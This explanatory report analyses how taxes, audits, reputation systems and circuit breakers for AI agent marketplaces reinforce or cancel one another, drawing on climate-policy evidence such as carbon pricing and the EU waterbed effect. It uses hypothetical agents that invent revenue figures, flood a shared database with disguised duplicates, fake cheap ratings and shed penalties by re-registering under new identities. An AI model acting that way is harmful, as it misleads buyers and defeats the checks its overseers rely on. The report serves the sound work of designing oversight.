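# How taxes, audits, reputation systems and circuit breakers for AI agents reinforce or undermine one another

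## What are the instruments, and what does it mean for them to interact?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, selling or calling software tools, with little step-by-step human direction. In most of today's agents, a large language model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model reads the result before planning the next one. An agent ecosystem consists of many agents with different owners that deal with one another on shared platforms. An agent's operator is the person or firm that runs it and is responsible for it.

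Researchers and officials have proposed various instruments, or separate means of oversight, for ecosystems of AI agents. Four come up often. A tax charges operators for harm, an audit inspects what their agents did, a reputation system publishes each agent's record, and a circuit breaker halts agents when activity runs out of bounds. Most proposals combine several, and lawmakers are already layering legal rules on AI. Whether combining instruments is wise depends on how they affect one another, which hardly anyone has tested on working agents. Most of the evidence comes from older fields, including climate policy, bank regulation and stock exchanges, with some from simulations of agent economies such as SWARM.

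### A marketplace of agents

In a hypothetical marketplace, agents sell services to other agents. A small importer wants a financial report on a supplier, so its agent hires one agent to collect news and company filings, another to pull revenue and profit figures out of them, and a third to work out the trends, paying each on delivery. Every agent on the marketplace can read and add to a shared database of company summaries. The importer sees a finished report and a bill. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes the same division of labour, in which a group of agents produces a financial analysis that no member could produce alone.

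A seller's agent may invent revenue figures, or fill the database with near-copies of existing entries, which makes every other agent's searches use more resources and return less accurate results. Hundreds of buying agents that share one language model may also react to a news item in the same second and swamp the sellers with orders, even though no single agent has misbehaved.

Marketplaces of this kind have begun to open. On 30 June 2026, the crypto exchange OKX launched a beta marketplace where agents post work, hire one another and pay in stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency), as The Block reported in *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid in stablecoins* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an earlier, smaller trial in which agents acting for 69 of the company's employees spent a week buying and selling the employees' belongings, with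 no human stepping in once trading began. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Most firms, however, have not gone this far. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. They found that organisations have many agents but rarely connect them on purpose.

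### How each instrument works

A tax on harm, which economists call a Pigouvian tax after Arthur Pigou, is a charge per unit of damage done to others, meant to make the operator bear that cost. It works by changing a price, and it requires somebody to measure the damage or a close proxy for it. For the shared database, Tomašev and colleagues suggest a fee that software calculates whenever an agent submits an entry, by comparing the entry with what the database already holds. An entry that is 95% redundant incurs a high fee and a new, verifiable one a low fee, which makes filling the database with junk unprofitable. The platform or a government could collect the fee. However, the fee is only as accurate as the measurement it is based on. Tomašev and colleagues concede that duplicates are sometimes useful, and a similarity score doesn't distinguish useful duplicates from useless ones.

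A transaction tax is cruder. It falls on every deal, harmful or not, and the collector only has to count deals. Tomašev and colleagues raise the idea of tiny charges on transactions between agents, because an agent that can send a million offers at almost no cost may well do so. They add that such charges carry their own risks.

An audit is an inspection of an agent's conduct or records, routine or at random, with consequences that depend on what the inspector finds. It directly changes what the inspector knows, and indirectly changes behaviour through the threat of a penalty. Suppose an operator saves $2 of work per report by inventing the revenue figures, and auditors check one report in fifty and always detect invented figures. Cheating then costs the operator a fiftieth of the penalty on average, so the penalty must exceed $100 to make honesty the cheaper choice. If auditors detect only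 half of the inventions, it must exceed $200. The auditor may be the platform, a regulator or a hired firm. All of them need records that operators cannot secretly change, which is why Tomašev and colleagues want agents' decisions logged in a ledger that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

A reputation system is a public record of past conduct that affects who will deal with an agent and on what terms. It is usually based on customer ratings, and a seller with a poor score loses work. A platform can run the system, or the record can sit on a public register that no single company controls. Either way, it captures only what raters notice. In two side runs of the market in *Project Deal*, Anthropic gave each participant a 50% chance of having a weaker model as their agent. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 when the stronger model was the seller's agent and $38 when the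 weaker one was. Yet participants rated the fairness of deals almost identically for both models, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. The pool was small and self-selected, but these participants' ratings would not have revealed the disadvantage of having a weaker agent.

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts an agent or a whole market when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. That quantity might be the number of deals per second between agents, or the share of computing power that one group of agents has taken. The halt gives somebody time to find out what is happening. Whoever controls the platform has to run the breaker, since nobody else can stop everyone at once. The usual warning is the "flash crash" of 2010, which *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites as a case of automated trading programs setting off a sudden market collapse. On the example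 marketplace, a breaker is the only one of the four instruments that would act within the second in which the buying agents swamp the sellers.

### Why people want to layer them

The case for using several instruments comes from security engineering, where it goes by the name of defence in depth: assume that each safeguard will sometimes fail, and put others behind it. *Distributional AGI Safety*, which appeared in December 2025, applies this to groups of agents whose combined abilities might one day amount to general intelligence. Its scheme has four layers:

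- market design, the rules and incentives of the place where agents trade;
- baseline agent safety, the standards each agent must meet before entry and afterwards;
- monitoring and oversight, by software and by trained people with authority to intervene;
- regulatory mechanisms, such as liability, insurance and international standards.

The market layer alone contains ten mechanisms. Sandboxes separate the market from the outside world, rewards and taxes shape incentives, permanent ledgers record what agents do, and circuit breakers stop cascades. Every agent has a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner, and its reputation determines its access. Smart contracts are programs that check results and release payment when set conditions are met. Agents register roles that restrict what they may do, filters remove malicious instructions from shared data, and caps limit sudden growth in collective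 capability.

Tomašev and colleagues also give an economic reason for not relying on inspection alone. Safety checks use computing power and slow an agent down, so a careful operator may lose customers to a careless one. They propose making safety certificates something that buyers pay extra for. Without such a reward, audits can shift business to sellers who avoid them.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues write that layered defences would be robust enough if their components' failures are "largely uncorrelated". That is a strong assumption for the four instruments here, because taxes, reputation scores and circuit breakers all sit in the market layer, alongside the ledgers that auditors would read, and most of them depend on knowing which agent is which. Reid and colleagues note that reputation works only with persistent identity, because an agent with a bad record can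 otherwise return under a new one. A new identity would also let an agent escape an unpaid tax bill or an audit penalty. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a design for a future network and contains no measurements of how any two of its mechanisms behave together.

### What exists in late 2026

Reputation systems are the most developed of these instruments. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) sorts the main technical standards for agents by function. The Model Context Protocol lets an agent reach a resource, x402 lets it pay, and ERC-8004 covers whether the agent is who it claims to be and has behaved well. No standard yet determines which agent gets a resource when many want it at once.

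ERC-8004 went live on 29 January 2026 as a set of public registers on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. The Ethereum project's page *AI agents* lists deployments on 16 networks. Operators had registered more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchain-based markets by October 2026, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), and x402 handled over 160 million agent payments in the year before June.

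These totals make the system look better than it is. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined every ERC-8004 registration and rating on three networks up to 13 May 2026. Between 3% and 15% of the agents, depending on the network, had a valid registration file that listed any service to contact. There were over 150,000 ratings, but they were very cheap to fake.

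Audits are less developed, and open markets lack outside inspectors. ERC-8004 provides for a register of independent checks, in which a validator repeats an agent's work or verifies a cryptographic proof of it, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of this register on the main networks. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left the register out for the same reason. Firms do check agents' work internally, and they mostly give agents tasks whose output a person can review or a program can test. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes the technology for auditing AI in general as still nascent.

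Circuit breakers exist for individual agents, since the software around a model can pause for human approval. For halting a whole market of agents, Tomašev and colleagues could point only to early work on protocols, and they acknowledge that many of their measures have yet to be developed in practice.

Taxes on the harm agents cause are still only proposals. Faivre and Cen list several plans before the US Congress and one measure that has passed, in which Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to the electricity data centres use. That tax applies to an input to AI, regardless of what an agent does with it. The closest existing equivalent to a transaction tax is the fee blockchains charge to process each entry. It makes users pay for the computing and storage they use, which also discourages them from flooding the network. But it does little to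 discourage fake ratings, since filing a rating costs a median of between 0.27 and 5.5 US cents, according to Xiong and colleagues.

### Two instruments at once

Finding out how two instruments interact requires four measurements of harm: with neither, with each alone, and with both. Suppose the marketplace measures the damage from junk entries and invented figures on a single scale and gets the following results.

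| | No audits | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| **No tax** | 100 | 90 |
| **Tax** | 80 | ? |

Of 100 units of harm, the tax alone removes 20 and audits alone remove 10. If the effects add, together they remove 30 and leave 70. The interaction effect is the difference between what two instruments achieve together and the sum of what each achieves alone. If H is the harm that remains under both, the interaction effect is (100 − H) − (20 + 10), or 70 − H.

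| Harm with both | Name | How it could come about on the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | Complements | Auditors expose operators who disguise copies to dodge the fee, so the fee bites harder |
| 70 | Effects add | The fee deters junk entries, audits deter invented figures, and neither touches the other problem |
| Between 70 and 80 | Partial substitutes | Some operators whom audits would have deterred have already stopped because of the fee |
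| 80 | Redundancy | All of them have already stopped |
| Above 80 | Perverse combination | Audits take staff away from checking the fee, and evasion grows by more than the audits prevent |

One instrument can be redundant while the other is not. If the tax and audits together leave 80, audits add nothing to the tax, but the tax still adds a good deal to audits, which would leave 90 on their own. A perverse combination can also be better than no oversight. If the two together leave 85, the marketplace is better off than at 100, the level without oversight, but it would be better off still with the tax alone.

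The labels also depend on what "adding" means. Suppose the tax prevents a fifth of all harmful acts and audits prevent a tenth of those that remain, with neither changing how well the other works. Harm then falls from 100 to 100 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 72, whereas subtracting each instrument's separate effect from 100 would give 70. The table therefore classes them as partial substitutes, but only because the tax leaves fewer harmful acts for audits to prevent. The gap widens as instruments get stronger. Two instruments that each remove 60% of harm alone cannot remove 120% together, so they must count as partial substitutes. Harm slightly above the additive figure is therefore weak evidence of a conflict. The labels can also change with the settings, because the four numbers apply to one tax rate and one audit frequency. A higher tax could make useful audits redundant.

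Besides reducing harm, instruments cost money to run, delay honest deals, and drive some honest deals away. The tax payment is not counted as a cost, because the money goes to somebody else who can use it. With harm and running costs both expressed in, say, thousands of dollars, the table looks like this for a pair that brings harm down to 68.

| Harm + cost | No audits | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| **No tax** | 100 + 0 = 100 | 90 + 8 = 98 |
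| **Tax** | 80 + 5 = 85 | 68 + 20 = 88 |

The tax and the audits are complements when judged by harm alone, since 68 is below 70. But running both costs 20, more than the sum of the 5 and 8 they cost separately, perhaps because operators must keep two sets of records and wait for two approvals. The total is then 88, which is worse than the 85 for the tax alone, so the pair is a perverse combination when judged by total cost. If one set of records served both purposes and the pair cost only 10, the total would fall to 78 and the audits would be well worth having.

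### One instrument per failure

The economist Jan Tinbergen argued in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952) that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has targets. Later writers often turn this rule into advice to assign one instrument to each market failure.

The reasoning is that of simultaneous equations. Say the marketplace wants to reduce junk entries, J, and invented figures, F, both of which start at 100. It can set a fee of *t* cents and audit *a* per cent of jobs, with these effects:

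J = 100 − 4*t* − *a*

F = 100 − *t* − 5*a*

To bring junk down to 60 with the fee alone, the marketplace must charge 10 cents, which leaves F at 90. With both instruments, it can choose J and F separately. For example, a fee of 8 cents and audits of 8% of jobs give J = 60 and F = 52. The second instrument adds control only if its effects differ from those of the first. If each percentage point of audits also cut junk by 4 and inventions by 1, every mix that brought J to 60 would still leave F at 90.

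The rule sets only a minimum, so it allows a second instrument against the same failure. It also assumes that the policymaker knows the numbers in the equations, which advocates of defence in depth doubt. The equations above also leave out interaction. Including it would require a term in *t* multiplied by *a*, which would make each percentage point of audits more or less effective as the fee rose. One cannot infer the size, or even the sign, of that term by counting targets.

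Real instruments seldom match failures one to one. In Reid and colleagues' framework, one control can address several kinds of failure, and one failure can call for several controls. Faivre and Cen give a single AI tax three purposes: correcting harmful activity, redistributing gains and losses, and paying for oversight. A tax that pays auditors' wages affects invented figures even if the price never changes any operator's behaviour. Faivre and Cen therefore call taxes complementary to other tools, but this is a policy judgement that they don't support with a table of four measurements.

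The four instruments overlap. *Distributional AGI Safety* describes a circuit breaker that can begin by raising transaction costs for unusually fast agents, in which case it initially works as a transaction tax. The paper also proposes, under the heading of reputation, that agents deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes work and forfeit it if an independent overseer finds malice or negligence, which combines an audit with a fine.

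AgentValve, a prototype payment system built by Zhang and colleagues, combines a reputation system, a spending cap and a penalty in one piece of software, so applying Tinbergen's rule to it would first require deciding how many instruments it is. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to others. A payment goes through only if a chain of these trust links connects the buyer to the seller with enough unused trust to cover it, and the payment then reserves that amount. The buyer releases the reserved trust if satisfied and destroys it if not. Honest agents can therefore never have more at risk with cheats than the trust they have extended to them, and in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities the exposure stayed within that limit.

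## Do combinations of instruments achieve more than single ones?

The largest body of evidence on combined instruments comes from climate policy, where governments have applied taxes, subsidies, bans and standards to the same polluters for more than two decades. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) searched about 1,500 policies from 1998 to 2022 for the ones that worked. The policies came from 41 countries, which produced 81% of the world's emissions in 2019. The results favour combinations, with taxes as the main exception, but they cover only successful policies and don't prove that the combined instruments strengthened one another.

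### How the search worked

A conventional evaluation compares places that have one policy with places that don't. With 1,500 policies to evaluate, every country has some, so no clean comparison group remains. Stechemesser and colleagues therefore started with the emissions and worked backwards to the policies.

They began by looking for sudden, lasting drops, without telling the software where or when any policy had started. For each of four sectors (buildings, electricity, industry and transport), they fitted an equation that looks roughly like this:

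ln *E* = country's usual level + effect of the year + controls + Σ (*τ* × step) + noise

Here *E* is one country's carbon dioxide emissions in one year. The controls are population, economic output, hot and cold weather, and the country's own long-run trend. Each "step" is a variable that equals 0 before a certain year and 1 from then on. The equation starts with hundreds of candidate steps, one for nearly every year in each country. An algorithm then discards those it cannot distinguish from noise, and the steps that remain are called breaks.

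The size of each break was then estimated against a control group of other countries at a similar level of development. It is expressed as *τ*, on a logarithmic scale, so a *τ* of −0.216 means that emissions fell to e^−0.216 = 0.806 of what they would otherwise have been, a cut of 19.4%. A second technique, which compares each country with a weighted blend of others, gave very similar estimates.

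The researchers looked for causes only after finding the breaks, using a database from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that sorts climate policies into 48 types. They counted a policy as a match if a government adopted or substantially tightened it within about two years of the break. This window allows for policies that take effect late and for firms that react early.

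### Large cuts usually came with several policies

Stechemesser and colleagues found 69 sudden drops in emissions and matched 63 of them to at least one policy. The average drop was 19.4%, and 70% of the matched drops were matched to two or more policies.

| Sector | Breaks | Average cut | Matched breaks with a policy mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 24 | 22.7% | 60% |
| Transport | 19 | 12.6% | 94% |
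| Industry | 16 | 18.4% | 54% |
| Electricity | 10 | 26.0% | 67% |

Most types of policy coincided with larger emission cuts when combined with other policies than when used alone. In buildings, bans and phase-outs of fossil-fuel heating coincided with an average cut of about 32% with other policies and about 13% alone. Labels and reductions in fossil-fuel subsidies appeared only alongside other policies. Taxation, which here includes carbon taxes, fuel taxes and emissions trading, was the only instrument that did about as well or better alone in every sector.

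Pricing was also the policy most often combined with others. In electricity, every mix that coincided with a large cut in emissions included some form of pricing. In developed countries' industrial sectors, pricing alone accounted for 43% of the successes. Stechemesser and colleagues' explanation is that profit-maximising firms respond to costs, while households choosing a car or a boiler often give too little weight to future fuel bills. In transport, where households make more of the decisions, a third of the successes in developed countries combined pricing with subsidies.

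Pricing made up about 13% of the electricity policies in developing countries but produced none of the large cuts there, although the number of cases is small. Stechemesser and colleagues suggest that power companies in these countries often don't operate in free markets, where a price could change their choices. The OECD, which contributed the policy data, adds in its summary of the study that some of the prices were too low.

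### Why the mixes may look better than they are

The figures for bans don't establish an interaction effect, because they don't show what the other policies in the mix would have achieved without the ban. A ban alone cuts emissions by 13%, leaving 87%. Suppose the other policies alone would have cut them by 22%, close to the sector's average break of 22.7%. If neither changed how well the other worked, together they would leave 0.87 × 0.78 = 68% of emissions, a cut of 32%. The mix would then beat the ban only because it contains more policies. By the definitions used for the marketplace, the ban and the other policies would be partial substitutes, since their combined cut of 32% is less than the 35% obtained by adding their separate cuts.

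Stechemesser and colleagues call their comparison "suggestive". They acknowledge that one policy may account for most of a mix's effect, and that another may be weakening that effect.

The sample is also a problem, because the method can detect only large breaks, with a minimum size that ranges from 4.5% to 13%. A mix that achieved nothing, or less than one of its instruments would have achieved alone, usually produces no such break and so is left out of the comparison.

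The matching is also loose. The 1,500 policies average about nine for each sector in each country, across 41 countries and four sectors, or one every two to three years over the 25-year period. A date picked at random would therefore often have a policy within two years of it, and sometimes several, so some of the 63 matches, and some of the mixes, are probably coincidences.

### The British power sector

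The best-documented case in the study is British electricity, where Stechemesser and colleagues found emission breaks in 2015 and 2016. In April 2013 the UK government began taxing the carbon in power stations' fuel, on top of the EU carbon market price, to guarantee a minimum total price known as the carbon price floor. The tax started at about £5 per tonne of carbon dioxide and reached £18 in 2015. Around the same time, the government supported renewable energy through guaranteed tariffs and auctions, tightened air pollution standards and announced an end to coal power. Coal's share of electricity generation fell from 40% in 2012 to 7% in 2017.

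It is hard to say how much of this was due to the tax. In its summary, INET Oxford, an economics institute whose researchers worked on the study, cites British coal power as a case where a price worked on its own. But the institute then credits the fall in British emissions to a minimum carbon price, renewable subsidies and a coal phase-out plan.

In *Carbon Pricing and Power Sector Decarbonisation*, Leroutier (2021) compared the UK with a "synthetic UK", a weighted average of five European countries in which Ireland counted for almost half and Slovakia for a quarter. These countries faced the same EU rules but not Britain's carbon tax. Leroutier estimates that the tax lowered power-sector emissions by 20% to 26% a year on average from 2013 to 2017, or 143 to 191 million tonnes in total. New renewable contracts and payments for reserve capacity cut emissions by at most 3.6 million tonnes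 over the same years, largely because few of the projects were running yet. A subsidy for converting coal plants to burn biomass, such as wood, had a larger effect. Excluding that effect lowers the top estimate for the tax from 191 to 164 million tonnes.

Other studies of the same tax reached different estimates. Gugler, Haxhimusa and Liebensteiner (2023), in *Carbon pricing and emissions*, estimated a fall of 26%, while Abrell, Kosch and Rausch (2021), in *How Effective Is Carbon Pricing?*, estimated only 6.2% for 2013 to 2016. Abrell and colleagues counted only the switch from coal to gas among existing plants and assumed that other policies had caused every plant closure, so they regard their figure as a lower bound. Much of the gap between 6% and 26% therefore depends on which policy is credited with closing coal plants.

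One of those policies was an EU air quality rule that let owners of older plants avoid its pollution limits if they agreed to run each plant for no more than 20,000 hours from 2008 and to close it by the end of 2015. Emissions from such plants fell sharply in the UK after 2012 but stayed fairly level in the synthetic UK, where many kept running past the deadline. Leroutier attributes roughly a third of the tax's lower-bound effect to this difference. The tax seems to have made owners respond more strongly to the existing rule.

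This is closer to a measured interaction than anything in the 41-country study, but it provides only two of the four measurements needed, the rule without the tax and the rule with it. The tax might have closed the same old plants even without the rule. Timing may also exaggerate the effect. British emissions peaked in 2012, mainly at these plants, whose owners had reason to burn coal before the tax began. Every hour they ran then left one fewer for later, so part of the fall after 2013 may be pollution that happened earlier instead.

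### Replications and contrary results

Later work supports the breaks themselves more strongly than their explanation. A forerunner of the 41-country study, by Koch and colleagues (2022), found ten large cuts in road transport emissions across 15 European countries and credited most of them to mixes of carbon or fuel taxes with incentives for cleaner vehicles. *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (Konrad, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma, 2026) re-examined that study with a different statistical method, which gives each possible break a probability. It confirmed most of the large cuts and also found slower declines that the older method had missed.

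Konrad and colleagues found no major reform in Sweden from 2014 to 2016 to explain the decline there, so they pointed to rising biofuel use and a congestion tax that Gothenburg had introduced in 2013. For a possible Danish break around 1999, they again found no major new policy and suggested the gradual tightening of an older carbon tax. When a country has enough policies in force, researchers can find an explanation of this sort for almost any decline. Konrad and colleagues call the assumption that policy caused the declines rather strong, and they avoid firm causal claims.

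Yao, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Effective climate policies for major emission reductions of ozone precursors*, applied the same approach to three kinds of pollutant that form ozone. They found 233 breaks and report that adding pricing to subsidies, bans or mandates brought up to 10% additional benefit. This extends the result to other pollutants, but it is a weak check on the original because they used the same policy data and their analysis also misses combinations that failed.

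Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues (2026), in *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions*, looked at the long-run effect of 3,917 policies in 43 countries instead of searching for sudden breaks. They measured specialisation by squaring each instrument type's share of a country's policies and adding up the squares. A country with only one type scores 1, and a country with equal numbers of six types scores 1/6. Countries with more policies reduced their emissions per unit of economic output faster, but so did countries that specialised in fewer types of instrument, which at first seems to contradict the case for mixes.

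The two findings are compatible because the researchers define variety differently. More than half of Estonia's policies are economic instruments, including carbon taxes, subsidies for electric vehicles and guaranteed tariffs for renewable power, so Arvanitopoulos and colleagues class the country as specialised. Stechemesser and colleagues would count a tax and a subsidy introduced together as a mix. Combining policies may therefore help even when spreading them evenly across many types does not. The specialisation result is also a correlation, and countries that specialise may differ from others in other ways.

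The long-run approach also addresses a criticism of the original study. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies* (2024), Michael Grubb of University College London objected that a search for large breaks misses the cumulative effect of thousands of smaller measures. Bob Ward of the London School of Economics cited the UK's Climate Change Act of 2008, which set binding carbon budgets but produced no sudden drop in emissions. Arvanitopoulos and colleagues estimate that all climate policies together avoided 3.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2022 alone, compared with a total of 0.6 to 1.8 billion for the successes that Stechemesser and colleagues identified. A search for breaks could therefore miss an instrument that works slowly, even if it accounts for much of the reduction in emissions.

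### When overlap wastes effort and when it helps

Economic theory gives reasons to expect either answer. The sceptical view is that overlapping instruments may do no better than one, and Stechemesser and colleagues cite Fankhauser, Hepburn and Park (2010) among the theoretical work behind it. If a carbon tax is $50 per tonne, firms will already take any measure that saves a tonne for $30, so a rule requiring that measure adds paperwork without cutting emissions further. A rule requiring a measure that costs $120 per tonne does cut emissions further, but a higher tax could have achieved the same cut through cheaper measures. Under a fixed cap on total emissions, a second instrument may not reduce the total, because cuts in one place allow others to emit more (the waterbed effect).

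One instrument can correct a weakness in another. A performance standard limits pollution per unit of output, such as carbon dioxide per unit of electricity. Power companies can meet it by running cleaner plants, but nobody pays for the pollution that remains, so customers use more electricity than they would if its price included the damage. Dimanchev and Knittel (2023) modelled the effect of adding a carbon price to such a standard. According to Scott and Stechemesser's 2025 review *Policy mixes outperform standalone measures in advancing emissions reductions*, the main result was that even a modest price makes the combination considerably more cost-effective, with diminishing returns as the mix relies more on pricing.

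A textbook calculation shows why the first part of a charge can prevent the most waste. Suppose each unit of electricity still causes $40 of damage that nobody pays for. The most wasteful units are those that customers value at barely more than the production cost, and even a small charge eliminates them. If use falls in a straight line as the charge rises, the remaining waste is proportional to the square of the damage left uncharged. A $20 charge therefore removes three quarters of the waste, leaving (20/40)² = one quarter. Raising the charge to $40 removes the remaining quarter.

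Whether combining instruments helps depends on what is already in place. A rule adds little if a price already covers the full damage, but adding a modest price to an existing rule can help a lot. Scott and Stechemesser note that few governments have set a carbon price close to the damage emissions cause, so combinations may still help. Their review makes a more confident case for combinations than the 2024 study did, but it relies heavily on that study, and Stechemesser is an author of both.

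### What carries over to AI agents

Bans and standards seem to work better when combined with a price, and the reason for this is the most transferable finding. Stechemesser and colleagues point out that such rules often cover only new cars or new appliances, and that efficiency gains can lead people to use the product more. A price also affects conduct that the rule does not name. On the marketplace described earlier, a ban on copying database entries word for word would leave agents free to submit reworded copies. The fee that Tomašev and colleagues suggest would still apply to those copies, provided the software recognised the similarity.

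However, a fee works only if the agent weighs it when choosing what to do, or if the operator notices the bill and changes the agent. Operators who run agents for profit have the same motive to respond as the industrial firms that reacted to carbon prices. But an agent instructed to finish a job no matter what will keep submitting junk, as will one whose operator pays a flat monthly subscription that covers all fees.

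A tax won't change even a responsive agent's behavior unless the agent has an alternative at a similar cost. Abrell and colleagues found that the effect of the British tax depended mainly on the relative prices of coal and gas, and only slightly on the tax rate. The tax had the most effect when the two fuels cost nearly the same and it changed which one was cheaper. A two-cent fee on duplicates gives an agent a reason to check for them if checking costs one cent, but if checking costs ten cents, the agent will pay the fee and submit the duplicate.

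## When is the gain from a second instrument cancelled elsewhere in the system?

Britain's carbon tax reduced emissions from British power stations, but those stations also belonged to the EU carbon market, which until 2018 had a fixed limit on total emissions. Power stations and factories in other countries could then use the permits that British plants no longer needed. A second instrument can therefore work as intended where it applies and still achieve little or nothing overall.

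### Why a fixed cap can undo a local measure

Under cap-and-trade, a government caps total carbon dioxide emissions and issues permits for that amount. Firms must hand over one permit for each tonne they emit. Firms that can cut emissions cheaply do so and sell their spare permits to firms that can't, and the permit price settles where demand for permits matches the cap. A carbon tax instead fixes the price and lets the quantity of emissions vary.

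Suppose one country in such a market closes a coal plant that emits a million tonnes a year. The owner no longer needs a million permits, so the permit price falls. A steelworks abroad that had planned to install a cleaner furnace finds it cheaper to buy permits and keep the old one. The price keeps falling until other firms are using all million permits, and total emissions again equal the cap. This is called the waterbed effect because pushing down one part of a waterbed makes another part rise.

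Under a carbon tax, closing the plant doesn't change the steelworks' tax rate, so the steelworks has no new reason to pollute and there is no waterbed effect.

A local measure can also lose some of its effect through leakage, which is harm that moves to a place with less strict oversight. When the coal plant closes, electricity becomes scarcer and more expensive, so plants in neighbouring countries run longer. This happens under a tax as well as a cap, because it results from the price of electricity, not the price of permits.

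### A formula for the combined effect

Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2025), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, put the two effects into one formula. It takes three steps:

1. A local measure cuts emissions in its own country by some amount, the local cut, while the permit price stays the same.
2. At that same permit price, emissions elsewhere in the market rise by a fraction L of the local cut. The demand for permits therefore falls by (1 − L) × local cut.
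3. The permit price now falls, and firms take up a fraction W of the permits this has freed. Only the fraction 1 − W remains as a real reduction.

Putting the steps together gives:

System-wide cut = (1 − L) × (1 − W) × local cut

L is the leakage rate and W is the size of the waterbed effect, which is 1 under a fixed cap and 0 under a tax. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Has Europe's Emissions Trading Scheme Taken Away a Country's Ability to Reduce Emissions?* gives an example in which a coal phase-out cuts a country's emissions by 100 tonnes. A third of that cut leaks to a neighbour (L = 1/3), leaving 67 tonnes. A waterbed effect of 50% (W = 0.5) cancels half of the remainder, so system-wide emissions fall by about 33 tonnes.

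The product (1 − L)(1 − W) shows which kind of combination the local measure and the carbon market form.

| Product | Outcome | Effect of a local cut of 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Complements | Total falls by more than 100 |
| 1 | Effects add | Total falls by 100 |
| Between 0 and 1 | Partial substitutes | Total falls by less than 100 |
| 0 | Redundancy | Total stays the same |
| Below 0 | Perverse combination | Total rises |

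### Why some measures leak and others do the opposite

The sign of L depends largely on the type of measure. A coal phase-out or a national carbon price restricts production in one country, and buyers turn to producers elsewhere, so L is positive. Subsidies for wind and solar power reduce demand for fossil-fuel electricity and lower the wholesale price, so coal and gas plants sell less both at home and in neighbouring countries. Emissions fall abroad too, so L is negative.

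For a rule that directly cuts production, Perino and colleagues derive the leakage rate from a model of two competing countries:

L = *d* × *s* / (*s* + *D*/*S*)

Here *d* is how dirty foreign production is relative to domestic production, and *s* is the foreign producers' market share. When the price rises by 1%, buyers cut back by *D*% and foreign producers expand by *S*%. With a foreign share of 20%, *D* = 0.5 and *S* = 5, the leakage rate is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or 67%, if both countries' plants are equally dirty. If the foreign plants are twice as dirty, the rate doubles to 133%, so the rule increases the demand for permits.

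A national carbon price can leak less than a production limit because it also gives domestic plants a reason to clean up. In the same example with dirty imports, leakage falls from 133% to 60% if plants have a moderate ability to do so.

### Estimates for Europe in 2020

Since 2018, the EU cap has varied with the number of unused permits. When firms hold a total of more than 833 million, the EU auctions fewer new ones, puts the difference into a reserve, and later cancels part of that reserve. A national measure that leaves permits unused can therefore shrink the cap.

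The rules behind the 2020 estimate remove 24% of any extra unused permits in each of the first two years and 12% of what remains in each later year. If this continues until 2030, the share left for other firms to use, W, is 0.76² × 0.88⁸ = 0.21. The 2022 version of the paper by Perino and colleagues extends the 24% rate by a year, which would lower W to 0.18, but its examples still use 0.21. For each measure, the table multiplies 1 − L by 1 − W, or 0.79.

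| Measure | L | Product |
|---|---|---|
| German support for renewables | −0.50 | 1.19 |
| Spanish support for renewables | −0.12 | 0.88 |
| Dutch flight tax | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| German coal phase-out | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Carbon price floor in Germany, France and the Benelux countries | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Dutch carbon price floor for electricity | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Hypothetical price floor with dirty imports | 1.33 | −0.26 |

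For every 100 tonnes that the Dutch price floor removes from Dutch power stations, total emissions fall by only 12. German support for renewables lowers the total by 119 tonnes for every 100 it saves in Germany. The hypothetical price floor raises the total by 26 tonnes, because production moves to plants that are twice as dirty. A fixed cap would prevent that increase, because the waterbed effect offsets increases in emissions as well as cuts.

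These are rough modelled values, not measurements of total emissions. The Dutch leakage rate comes from a simulation by the consultancy Frontier Economics, in which Dutch emissions fall by 26 million tonnes in 2030 but EU emissions fall by only 4 million. The evidence on the flight tax is firmer, although it counts passengers rather than emissions. While the Netherlands charged the tax, from July 2008 to July 2009, nearly two million fewer passengers flew from Amsterdam, but about a million more Dutch passengers flew from foreign airports.

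The labels also compare the total cut with the local cut, whereas the four-measurement test used for the agent marketplace compares the total with what each instrument achieves alone. Leakage can occur without a carbon market. Assuming the same local effect and leakage, German subsidies without a carbon market would have saved 150 tonnes in total for every 100 saved in Germany. The market reduces this to 119. By the stricter four-measurement test, the subsidies and the carbon market are therefore partial substitutes, even though the product is above 1. Only the waterbed effect is an interaction between the two instruments, and it is the part a regulator can change by redesigning the cap.

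### How the EU market has changed since

The same calculation gives a W of 0.53 for measures that take effect in 2025, since the reserve has fewer years left to remove permits, and a W of 1 for measures that take effect from 2030, when removals are assumed to stop. The product for German renewables support then falls from 1.19 in 2020 to 0.71 in 2025 and 0 in 2030. The end date is uncertain. Estimates of when the stock of unused permits will drop below 833 million range from 2022 to the late 2030s.

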